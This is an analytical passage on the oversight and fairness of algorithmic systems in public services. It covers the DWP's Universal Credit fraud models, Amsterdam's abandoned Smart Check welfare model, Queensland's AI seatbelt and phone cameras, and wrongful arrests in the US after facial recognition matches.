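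Trendall reports that Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used the lack of data as an excuse. DWP can't force claimants to disclose their religion or ethnicity, and fraudsters may give false answers. But after deciding people's requests, it could invite a random sample of them to answer a confidential survey, and try to check whether non-response was distorting the results.

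The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the post-Brexit rights of European citizens in the UK, reached a more favorable conclusion about nationality. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026), it said classified information from DWP had assured it that the model does not use nationality, "or similar", as a risk factor. The IMA took no further action.

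The Dutch model, by contrast, used citizenship directly. But a model that does not use nationality can still refer non-UK nationals more often if other details of their claims tend to differ. The IMA also concluded that European citizens with protected rights are at no increased risk of disadvantage from the model, which is harder to reconcile with the 2.27 figure in the fairness assessment. European citizens may differ from other non-UK nationals, but DWP did not publish separate results for them. The IMA may also not regard an extra check as a disadvantage. Because the evidence is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is right.

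### Small savings, limited disclosure

Peter Schofield, then DWP's permanent secretary, told MPs that over three years staff had refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, directly saving less than £5 million. Trendall calculates that this average of about 2,300 refusals a year is less than 0.2 percent of the number of advances paid in 2024–25. DWP did not tell him whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost.

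These savings are small compared with the fall in fraud that DWP partly credits to the model. DWP estimates that losses on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Schofield said that DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud than the model had stopped directly. That is plausible, since fraudsters may give up when they expect checks, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed.

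Even the estimate of direct savings may be too high. DWP counts the value of the refused requests as savings, but some of the 7,000 people may have been entitled to an advance. Refusing them would save little or nothing in the long run, because an advance is a loan that DWP recovers from later payments. It would also leave them without money at the start of their claim, which advances are meant to cover.

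People whose requests staff approve usually face only a short delay. DWP found that the median request flagged by the model and then approved was paid one day late, while the median request that no control had flagged was paid the same day. Requests referred by other fraud controls had the same one-day delay. A median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and even one day may matter to a person with no money for food. But the delay is far less harmful than HMRC's practice of stopping child benefit before asking any questions.

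DWP argues that without targeted checks it would have to let fraud continue or make everyone prove their circumstances before getting an advance. It used to require face-to-face appointments for this. It also stresses that a person always makes the decision and says publishing too much would help fraudsters. Schofield made the last point to MPs in early 2025, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

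Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the low savings raise doubts about whether the model is proportionate. DWP withheld information from 17 fields of its transparency record, citing a freedom of information exemption for material that could hinder crime prevention. Selman pointed out that people who make a freedom of information request can challenge such an exemption, but they have no equivalent way to challenge what a department leaves out of a transparency record.

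The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wants DWP to halt any tool with unexplained bias. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the group says the model scored around one million people in a year and accuses DWP of going to court to keep details of its data risks secret.

DWP has a good reason to hide which details of a claim raise the score, since a fraudster could change them. But publishing the number of requests the model flags and the share that staff refuse would help fraudsters little, and it would let the public calculate the model's apparent precision.

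Trendall reported in April 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) planned to publish an assessment of the model's effectiveness and details of the retraining later that year. DWP (2026) wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the assessment on July 10, and the committee published the letter on September 3.

Overpayments across Universal Credit fell from 9.7 percent of spending in 2024–25 to 8.5 percent in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The auditors attribute most of the fall to less fraud involving earnings, such as undeclared income from self-employment, so the fall is not evidence that the advances model works.

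### Targeted Case Review

Most of DWP's checks on Universal Credit have not depended on machine learning. Under Targeted Case Review, staff ask people who already receive the benefit for documents and look for mistakes in their payments. The program began in February 2022 with seven staff. By March 2025 it had about 6,000, including employees of the outsourcing company TP, and they had reviewed 1.15 million claims. In *Universal Credit*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Andrew Western (2024) said DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose these cases.

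The reviews had saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025, more than a hundred times as much as the advances model had. The estimate includes future overpayments that DWP believes it prevented. The National Audit Office found that 20 percent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, below the 24 percent DWP had expected. If the same rate applied to all 1.15 million reviews, about 920,000 were of people who were being paid correctly.

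DWP also found errors in 24 percent of the random sample of claims it used for its annual fraud and error statistics, so its "targeted" reviews found errors less often than random checks did. DWP says the two figures are hard to compare because it counts errors as small as 10 pence in the random sample but looks for larger ones in the reviews. This could explain the gap, and a program that finds fewer but larger errors may still save more money, but the reviews are no easier for people whose payments were correct.

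Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had gone through a review and concluded that the program raises significant questions about fair process. One man told Big Brother Watch that DWP's demands for evidence had put him under "psychological strain", made worse by its failure to explain them. His case doesn't show how common such experiences are, but Big Brother Watch expects DWP to review more than two million people by the end of the decade.

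In 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* quotes the department as saying its staff will always make the decisions. Sarah Healey, the permanent secretary, said that existing safeguards would apply and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged some groups, and said that only 21 percent of reviews find payment errors.

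Choosing cases better could spare many people an unnecessary review. Errors are also much more common in these claims than fraud appears to be in requests for advances, so a model of the same quality would have higher precision. But even if the model doubled the share of reviews that find an error, from 21 to 42 percent, most of the people it selected would still be receiving the right amount. DWP could measure the improvement by mixing the model's selections with randomly chosen claims and having staff review them without knowing which are which, as it does with advances. It would also have to count errors above the same threshold in both groups, or the comparison would have the same flaw as the one between the existing reviews and the annual statistics.

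## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

DWP lacked the data to test its advances model for most kinds of discrimination. Amsterdam made such tests central to Smart Check, a machine-learning model its welfare department developed from 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. After a correction, the model passed the city's main bias test. When the city tried it on real applicants in 2023, it wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The city dropped the model that November.

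Much of the evidence comes from a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, but privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that city officials instead ran the reporters' tests on the records and returned the totals. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom's account of its methods, reports that the tests did not fully reproduce the city's earlier results. Small differences between groups should therefore carry little weight.

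### What the model learned from

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker screens the application and can send it to enforcement staff, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The figures appear in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

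The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that staff would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people from running up debts than to catch fraudsters, since recipients have to repay any money they were not entitled to. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

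Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model learns how each characteristic relates to the outcome and adds up the contributions, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, labeled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. As with the childcare and DWP models, any bias in the labels could carry over into the new model, even though it did not use nationality.

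The training data also covered only people somebody had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on this data is likely to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, unless its developers correct for the difference.

### Safeguards and objections

The childcare benefits scandal had made officials cautious. They left gender, nationality and age out of the model, and avoided characteristics such as postal code that can stand in for ethnicity. They also consulted the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved the project.

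Amsterdam intended a flag only to start a human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and someone from the income department would decide. DWP hides its model's scores from reviewers, but Amsterdam let staff see which data had led to a flag, and relied on training and written instructions to prevent automation bias. The entry doesn't include how often staff overrode a flag, so it is unclear how much the first check achieved.

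The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the project to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop it. The council argued that analyzing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. That figure is plausible, since caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people and investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of those cases. The council also objected to the lack of democratic control and to the use of birth year, which the model included at the time.

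*Slimme Check* (the model's Dutch name), a 2024 account on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, presents this as a success for citizen participation. The city removed birth year and other variables in response, but it rejected the council's main recommendation, and the council stopped taking part. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot began.

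### Reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

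The city tried to correct the bias by nationality through reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. As a simplified example, suppose the training data contains 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labeled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers give each labeled non-Western case a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each labeled Western case a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. They swap the two groups' weights for the unlabeled cases. Each group now counts as if investigators had labeled half of it, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of error.

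Reweighting changes how much each application counts in training but does not correct its label, so the model still learned from any application an investigator had labeled wrongly. The method also treats a difference between groups the same way whether it came from investigators' prejudice or from, say, applicants' unfamiliarity with Dutch forms.

The correction worked by the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags in the test data. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the other disparities.

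### Why the measures of fairness conflict

The results depend on what "wrongly flagged more often" means. The following reconstruction for 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants is based on the error rates Lighthouse Reports published for the model's first version.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, according to staff | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
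| Wrongful flags as a share of people not worth investigating | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |

The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged (third row), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were worse off by about 30 percent on this measure and by 70 percent on the false positive rate (fourth row). But the last row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong.

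If the city had required a higher score to flag non-Dutch applicants, it could have reduced their wrongful flags (third row) to 137, the same number as for Dutch applicants. This would have removed the weakest flags, so the remaining flags of non-Dutch applicants would have been right even more often, and the gap in the last row would have grown. Lighthouse found that this gap did grow substantially after the reweighting. The false positive rates would also have remained unequal, at 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones.

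The conflict arises because the two groups have different base rates. Let *b* be a group's base rate and *d* the share of its real cases that the model detects. By the formula for precision, if two groups have the same precision and the same false positive rate (above zero), they must also have the same value of *bd* / (1 − *b*). The base rate was 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the other group, so the model would have to detect real cases about 1.7 times as often among Dutch applicants. The developers could therefore equalize any two of precision, false positive rate and detection rate, but not all three.

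A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse overstates the trade-off when it argues that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. It's also unclear how much of the difference in base rates was real, because both rates depend on the judgment of city staff.

Correcting one disparity can also increase another. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. An invented example, with 1,000 applicants in each of the first four rows, shows how this can happen.

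| Wrongful flags | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Western, no children | 50 | 60 |
| Western, with children | 70 | 120 |
| Non-Western, no children | 110 | 60 |
| Non-Western, with children | 130 | 120 |
| **All Western** | **120** | **180** |
| **All non-Western** | **240** | **180** |
| **All without children** | **160** | **120** |
| **All with children** | **200** | **240** |

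The retrained model might produce this result if it relied less on the number of past addresses and more on the applicant's housing situation. The total remains 360, and the gap by nationality disappears. But parents, who had 25 percent more wrongful flags than people without children, now have twice as many. Western parents bear most of the harm, which a test by nationality alone would not reveal.

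Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in writing that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. The city could test some of these combinations, but each further division leaves fewer people in each group and makes the results less reliable.

### The live pilot

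The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, although other accounts give slightly different dates. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

The reporters found that Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and that its flags were about as likely to be correct as theirs. Their articles don't give the number of flags or the share that proved correct, though Lighthouse has published the aggregate data behind its analysis. That data suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, which would be easy to fix.

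Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's account. If the model flagged more people with about the same precision, it must have produced more wrongful flags. Lighthouse's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and draws on data that the city supplied.

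Neither account is based on a good comparison. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. But according to Lighthouse, Smart Check had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. In a stronger design, caseworkers would also have screened every application independently, and investigators would have checked both sets of flags without knowing their source, much as DWP's reviewers do.

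The biases also reversed. Before reweighting, the model had wrongly flagged men more often than women, and non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. In the pilot, women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Lighthouse could not fully explain the reversal. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, or the new applicants may have differed from those in the test data.

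Chance could also explain some of the reversal. With 80 wrongful flags, for example, a 22 percent gap would mean 44 women and 36 men, which could easily happen with an unbiased model. With equal numbers of men and women among 1,600 applicants, the model would have needed to wrongly flag about 300 people before a gap of this size was clearly more than luck. Openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive, which may be fairer than saying the pilot proved discrimination against women.

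### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition for continuing, and Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, said the city could not "definitely" say the model met that condition. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Groot Wassink later said he would have found an algorithm with enormous bias very difficult to justify. The city council backed his decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

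The city's safeguards worked overall, because it checked its results by group, found a problem and stopped before the model had affected many people. But most of the individual safeguards had missed the problem. The outside reviewers had approved the project, and the reweighted model had passed its main test. Before the pilot, the city had claimed on the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The project ended only because the city had results from real applicants and an alderman was willing to act on them, so an authority that tested its model only before launch would have kept using it.

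De Zwart concludes that the city should never have tried. In early November 2023 he had advised it to stop because the model risked automating unequal treatment and its benefits were too uncertain to justify that risk. Amnesty International (2023) argued more generally that developing algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination is almost impossible in practice. Bodaar, who had supported the project, came to a similar view about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, telling reporters, "Niente, zero, nada. We're not going to do that anymore."

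However, the caseworkers were biased too. When the city tested their selections, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the model had been in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that dropping the model also meant choosing to go back to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

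This is a good argument against treating the old process as neutral, but a weaker one for Smart Check, which had to improve on that process to justify its cost and its use of applicants' data, and probably didn't. The pilot gives little reason to expect a large benefit from a better model, though it doesn't show that one would fail. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said her group had always said that the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to address its distrust of recipients and the paperwork it required of them. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

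### Back to caseworkers

The city returned to screening by caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center article. It has meanwhile reduced some of the paperwork. Under rules that Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) published in March 2025, staff ask for further proof before granting income support only if they have a specific reason, such as a discrepancy they find while handling the application.

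Groot Wassink also planned to test the city's own staff for bias. In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, he wrote that bias could not be prevented entirely because everyone has it. Enforcement staff would keep investigating cases that raised suspicion, but would also check some at random to see whether bias played a role.

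## AI road cameras in Queensland: human checking of images at scale

In 2024, roadside cameras in Queensland, Australia, used machine-learning image recognition to flag about 2.7 million possible phone and seatbelt offences. Human reviewers check every flag before the state issues a fine, and they rejected roughly 96 percent that year. Amsterdam's welfare staff also checked every flag, but they had to infer what someone did from records, while Queensland's reviewers have a photograph of the alleged offence. This makes their job easier, though drivers still dispute what the photographs show and whether the state should have fined them.

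### From photograph to fine

Queensland's transport department first used the cameras in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. A contractor, Acusensus, owns and manages the cameras and software. In 2024 the program had nine portable devices and covered 12 fixed lanes.

*Harnessing AI*, a law journal article by Brown and Raj (2026), describes how the cameras work. The cameras use a very short exposure so that moving cars don't blur, and light each car with infrared. Brightness in the resulting greyscale image depends on how well a material reflects infrared, so a dark seatbelt can look white. One image shows the number plate, a second shows the driver's head and upper body, and a third, taken from a steeper angle, shows the driver's lap. The passenger may also appear, but often less clearly.

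The software looks for a phone or a missing or badly worn seatbelt. If it finds no possible offence, it deletes the images, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Otherwise, software obscures irrelevant details for privacy, and a reviewer at the contractor checks the images. The contractor passes likely offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review each case before the office issues a fine. The notice goes to the vehicle's registered owner, who can name another driver. The fine is now A$1,251, and a seatbelt offence also carries four demerit points.

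The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers at each stage for 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by the contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The software can assess the same vehicle for both kinds of offence, so the number of vehicles was lower than 208.4 million.

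### What the rejections reveal

The contractor's staff rejected about 95 percent of the flags, and the Revenue Office rejected about 17 percent of the rest. The office may have dropped some cases for reasons unrelated to the driver's conduct, such as an unreadable number plate.

An override rate of 96 percent makes the software look less accurate than it was. If every fine was correct, the software flagged only about 1.2 percent of the assessments in which there was no offence. But offences were so rare that only about 4 percent of its flags were correct. The number of flags also depends on the threshold for flagging an image. The Queensland Audit Office noted that sending many images to the contractor's reviewers lets them check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves. A higher threshold would probably lower the override rate even if the reviewers worked as before.

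The contractor's staff were clearly not rubber-stamping the flags. Without the Revenue Office's review, the state would have issued another 23,000 fines, worth about A$28 million at roughly A$1,200 each. But these rejections don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were correct.

Suppose that 110,000 of the 2.7 million flags were for real offences, and that reviewers upheld 92 percent of these and one in 200 of the others. The state would have issued about 114,000 fines, close to the actual number. The reviewers would have decided more than 99 percent of the flags correctly, but about one fine in nine would be wrong. Most of the rejected images may have been easy to reject, so a high override rate is weak evidence of how well reviewers handle the difficult ones.

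### Unclear images

Sunlight can overexpose parts of the image, particularly on the passenger's side, and make a seatbelt invisible. A belt can also blend into clothing that reflects infrared equally well, or be hidden under a scarf or long hair. Brown and Raj found hundreds of very poor images from Queensland fines that had been posted on social media. Drivers are more likely to post a doubtful image than a clear one, so this doesn't show how common such images are.

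The transport department says that adjudicators issue no fine if glare, reflection or weather keeps them from clearly seeing an offence. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences* quotes this assurance but objects that the council has seen images clearly affected by glare. Brown and Raj write that if reviewers can't see the belt crossing the shoulder, they treat it as being under the arm, even if they can't see it there either. Brown and Raj cite no document for this claim. The same unclear image would clear a driver under the department's account but lead to a fine under theirs. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because the government has not published the "business rules" that reviewers follow.

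Nearly 75 percent of seatbelt fines in Queensland were for wearing a belt incorrectly rather than not wearing one, according to a 2023 ministerial statement that Brown and Raj cite. In neighboring New South Wales, the figure was 88 percent of camera-detected fines in 2024–25, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). Whether a belt runs over or under an arm is harder to judge from a greyscale photograph than whether there is a belt at all.

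Body shape may also make seatbelt images harder to judge. Based on the department's published examples, Brown and Raj suspect that reviewers expect a belt to cross the chest in a straight line at about 45 degrees. The angle can differ for people who are short, pregnant or overweight, and for women with larger breasts. This is a plausible source of bias, but there are no published error rates for these groups.

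Avinash Singh, a traffic lawyer, said in WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow* that cameras in Australia had flagged wallets, glasses cases and battery packs as phones. Singh has a commercial interest in drivers contesting fines and gave no figures, but reviewers could easily make the same mistake if only part of the object is visible.

### Correct images, wrong penalties

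The state can impose the wrong penalty even when reviewers read an image correctly. In September 2023, the Queensland government announced that it had wrongly given double demerit points to almost 2,000 drivers, which led to 626 incorrect license suspensions. Mulach reports in *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* that all of these drivers had committed an offence and that the government blamed a human "input" error in the program's design. Reviewers could not have caught that error by looking more closely at the photographs.

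Some people also have a medical reason not to wear a seatbelt, which a camera can't record. James Lister, who chairs a parliamentary committee that examined the audit, said at the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) that some constituents had long kept a doctor's letter in the car to show police. When the cameras arrived, he said, this letter was no longer enough and drivers had to complete a new form.

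The most common dispute about responsibility concerns passengers. Queensland law requires the driver to "ensure" that everyone in the vehicle wears a seatbelt properly, so a driver can get a fine and demerit points because another adult moved a belt during the journey. In 2022–23, 63 percent of the seatbelt fines issued to drivers were for a passenger's belt.

### Challenges and withdrawals

The audit office's total of 114,000 fines includes fines the state later withdrew, but the office did not report how many. In February 2025, Michael Berkman, a member of the state parliament, asked Transport Minister Brent Mickelberg for the system's false positive rate in testing and the share of fines that drivers contested, successfully or not. In his answer to the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), Mickelberg gave no figures and referred the matter to the treasurer. Berkman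 asked the treasurer similar questions in April.

In Western Australia, which uses similar cameras, drivers had about 5,700 fines overturned, or roughly 7 percent, according to the motoring site WhichCar. The same share in Queensland would be about 8,000 of the fines issued in 2024, but the two states' laws and procedures differ. The 7 percent is not an error rate, because a fine can be overturned even when the image is accurate. Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said prosecutors were dropping cases they had no reasonable prospect of winning. The figure also leaves out people who paid a wrongful fine.

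A high rate of payment is poor evidence that Queensland's fines are correct, because paying can be the rational choice even for an innocent driver. Brown and Raj report that seatbelt notices do not mention the option of asking for a review online. If the Revenue Office rejects a review, the driver has to pay or go to court, which usually takes at least two appearances. A driver who disputes the camera's accuracy and loses may also have to pay A$8,000 to A$12,000 for the contractor's expert witnesses.

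Successful challenges may not help other drivers either. *Queensland's seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, describes prosecutors dropping cases at the last minute, so the court never heard the complaints about the cameras. Robodebt's administrators likewise avoided a wider ruling by not appealing their tribunal losses.

### What the auditors found missing

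State policy has required agencies to assess the ethical risks of their AI systems since September 2024. A year later, the transport department had not fully assessed the cameras. It had commissioned privacy assessments, including one by the consultancy IIS Partners (2024), but the Queensland Audit Office found that these covered only some of the risks. The department also had no complete list of the AI systems it used. It had oversight boards and clear responsibilities for the camera program, but had not assessed whether its controls were complete or effective.

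The department monitors the contractor through performance targets in the contract, quarterly meetings with the company, and weekly audits of whether the software's results agree with human assessments. Tony Guerrero, a director at the audit office, told the parliamentary committee that the findings are used to train the model.

If reviewers regularly mistake a seatbelt hidden from view for one worn under the arm, the weekly audits will not reveal it, and the software may learn the same mistake, as the welfare models could. The audit office did not examine the software's code, and the figures it published on the program's "accuracy" are counts of images and fines, not error rates.

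Acusensus supplies the software, the first human review and the experts who defend the device in court, roles that would be better kept apart. According to the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties, the department told the council that it could not release the supplier's commercially sensitive information, and that only the supplier could be considered an expert on its own device. A driver who challenges the system's accuracy therefore depends largely on evidence from the company that built it.

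The department could measure accuracy more easily than a welfare agency could. It could have volunteers of different builds drive past the cameras in varied light, with their belts worn correctly or incorrectly, and mix those images with ordinary ones. Because it would know the right answer for each test image, it could measure errors by both the software and the reviewers. Brown and Raj similarly call for published validation data from vehicles traveling at speed in Australian conditions.

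The department agreed to the audit office's recommendations. According to WhichCar, Mickelberg said the program's governance was already "well-positioned" to manage ethical risks.

### Visible and inferred evidence

A road camera's photograph is both the reason for the flag and the main evidence of the offence, so a reviewer can often decide without contacting anyone. HMRC's staff, by contrast, could not tell from a flight booking whether a family had left the country. If each review took ten seconds, the contractor's 2.7 million reviews in 2024 would have taken 7,500 hours, about what four or five full-time employees work in a year. Properly checking that many benefit claims would require far more staff.

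The offences are also narrower than fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency had to establish that a claimant had misled it on purpose, which wage records could not show. In Queensland, it is an offence for a phone to rest on any part of the driver's body. IBTimes UK's *Woman Had Phone Face-Down on Her Lap While Driving* describes how Krista Campbell received a fine, although she said that the phone was face down and both her hands were on the wheel. People may think the rule too strict, but it is easy to apply to a photograph because a reviewer does not need to know whether the driver used the phone.

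Letting the accused see the evidence also helps, though drivers and reviewers may not see it equally well. In a letter published by the Queensland Parliament (2022), the government replied to a petition about the quality and size of the images on seatbelt notices. It said that the law did not require it to include any image and that it provided them "as a courtesy". Drivers also learn of the alleged offence only when the notice arrives, whereas at a roadside stop they could have shown the officer how the belt was sitting.

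The case of Hugo Burton, a 22-year-old software engineer, shows another limit of checking images. A camera over a Brisbane freeway photographed his passenger with the seatbelt under his arm, and Burton was fined about A$1,200. He did not dispute what the image showed. The passenger had moved the belt during the trip, and Burton argued in court that he could not safely have kept checking it while driving.

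Magistrate Kerry Magee agreed and dismissed the fine in January 2026. *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* (McArthur, 2026) reports that she found the department had failed to exclude the possibility that Burton "honestly and reasonably believed" his passenger was wearing the belt properly. The case took Burton three court appearances, according to a news video on Dailymotion.

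The software and the reviewers had read the photograph correctly, but the outcome depended on what Burton believed, which a clearer image or a more careful reviewer could not have revealed. As in the welfare cases, somebody had to ask him what had happened.

Many other fines could raise the same question. If 63 percent of seatbelt fines are for passengers and 75 percent are for incorrect wear, then at least 38 percent are for passengers who wore the belt incorrectly. Magee said the prosecution would "have some difficulty" in any case where the passenger's belt stayed fastened, although a magistrate's ruling does not bind other courts.

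The government's 2026 transport bill changes this rule by letting drivers name the passenger responsible for a camera-detected seatbelt offence and removing the driver's demerit points for passengers' offences, according to QLS Proctor's *Budget sitting includes youth justice dangerous driving bills* (2026). Head Topics' *Queensland Drug Driving Laws* (2026) reports that the bill has become law, with some of its other measures due in 2027. The change should spare drivers like Burton, but a passenger whose belt doesn't show in the photograph could still be wrongly fined.

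## Police facial recognition and wrongful arrests

A police officer who reviews a facial recognition match has to decide whether two pictures show the same stranger. This is harder than looking for a phone in a driver's hand, as reviewers of Queensland's road camera photographs do. A mistake can also put an innocent person in jail. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 16 people after false matches. In some of these cases, calling an employer or checking bank records would have cleared the suspect.

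### Searching a database and scanning a crowd

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In a retrospective search, they compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces, such as custody or driver's license photographs. In live recognition, cameras film everyone who walks past, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for.

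Live and retrospective systems both convert each face into a set of numbers and calculate a *similarity score* for each pair of faces. The score is not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. A live system alerts officers when a score passes a set threshold. A retrospective search usually produces a *candidate list*, ranked by score, from which somebody picks the most promising face. If the search has no threshold, it returns a list even when the culprit is not in the database, and that list contains the innocent people who look most like him.

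Larger databases contain more of these lookalikes. Let *f* be the chance that two different people score above the threshold, and *N* the number of faces in the database. A search for someone who isn't in it will return *Nf* wrong candidates on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Suppose *f*, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in ten million. London's Metropolitan Police used watchlists of about 16,800 people in January 2026 (Metropolitan Police, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*). A passer-by who isn't on the list would have a 0.17 percent chance of setting off an alert. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photos (Liberty Investigates, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). At the same threshold, a search of that database would return about two wrong candidates on average, with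 an 85 percent chance of at least one. The best match among 19 million strangers will also tend to look more like the suspect than the best match among 16,800, so it is harder for a human reviewer to reject.

### How Detroit police arrested Robert Williams

In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams for the 2018 theft of watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false facial recognition match, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*.

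Williams's 2021 complaint against the city describes how the video led police to him. The footage was dim, and the thief wore a cap and did not look straight at the camera. Detroit police sent a still to the Michigan State Police, whose software compared it with a database that included driver's license photos. Williams's license photo was among the possible matches. A state police examiner sent it to Detroit police in a report marked as an investigative lead only, not grounds for arrest.

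The detective put Williams's photo in a line-up with five others and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked Williams, and the detective used her choice to apply for an arrest warrant. The lawsuit alleged that he misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the case page of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams. The police department had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

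Officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. He had been driving home from work at the time of the theft. The department later admitted to "sloppy investigative work", according to a news article reposted by techyes.

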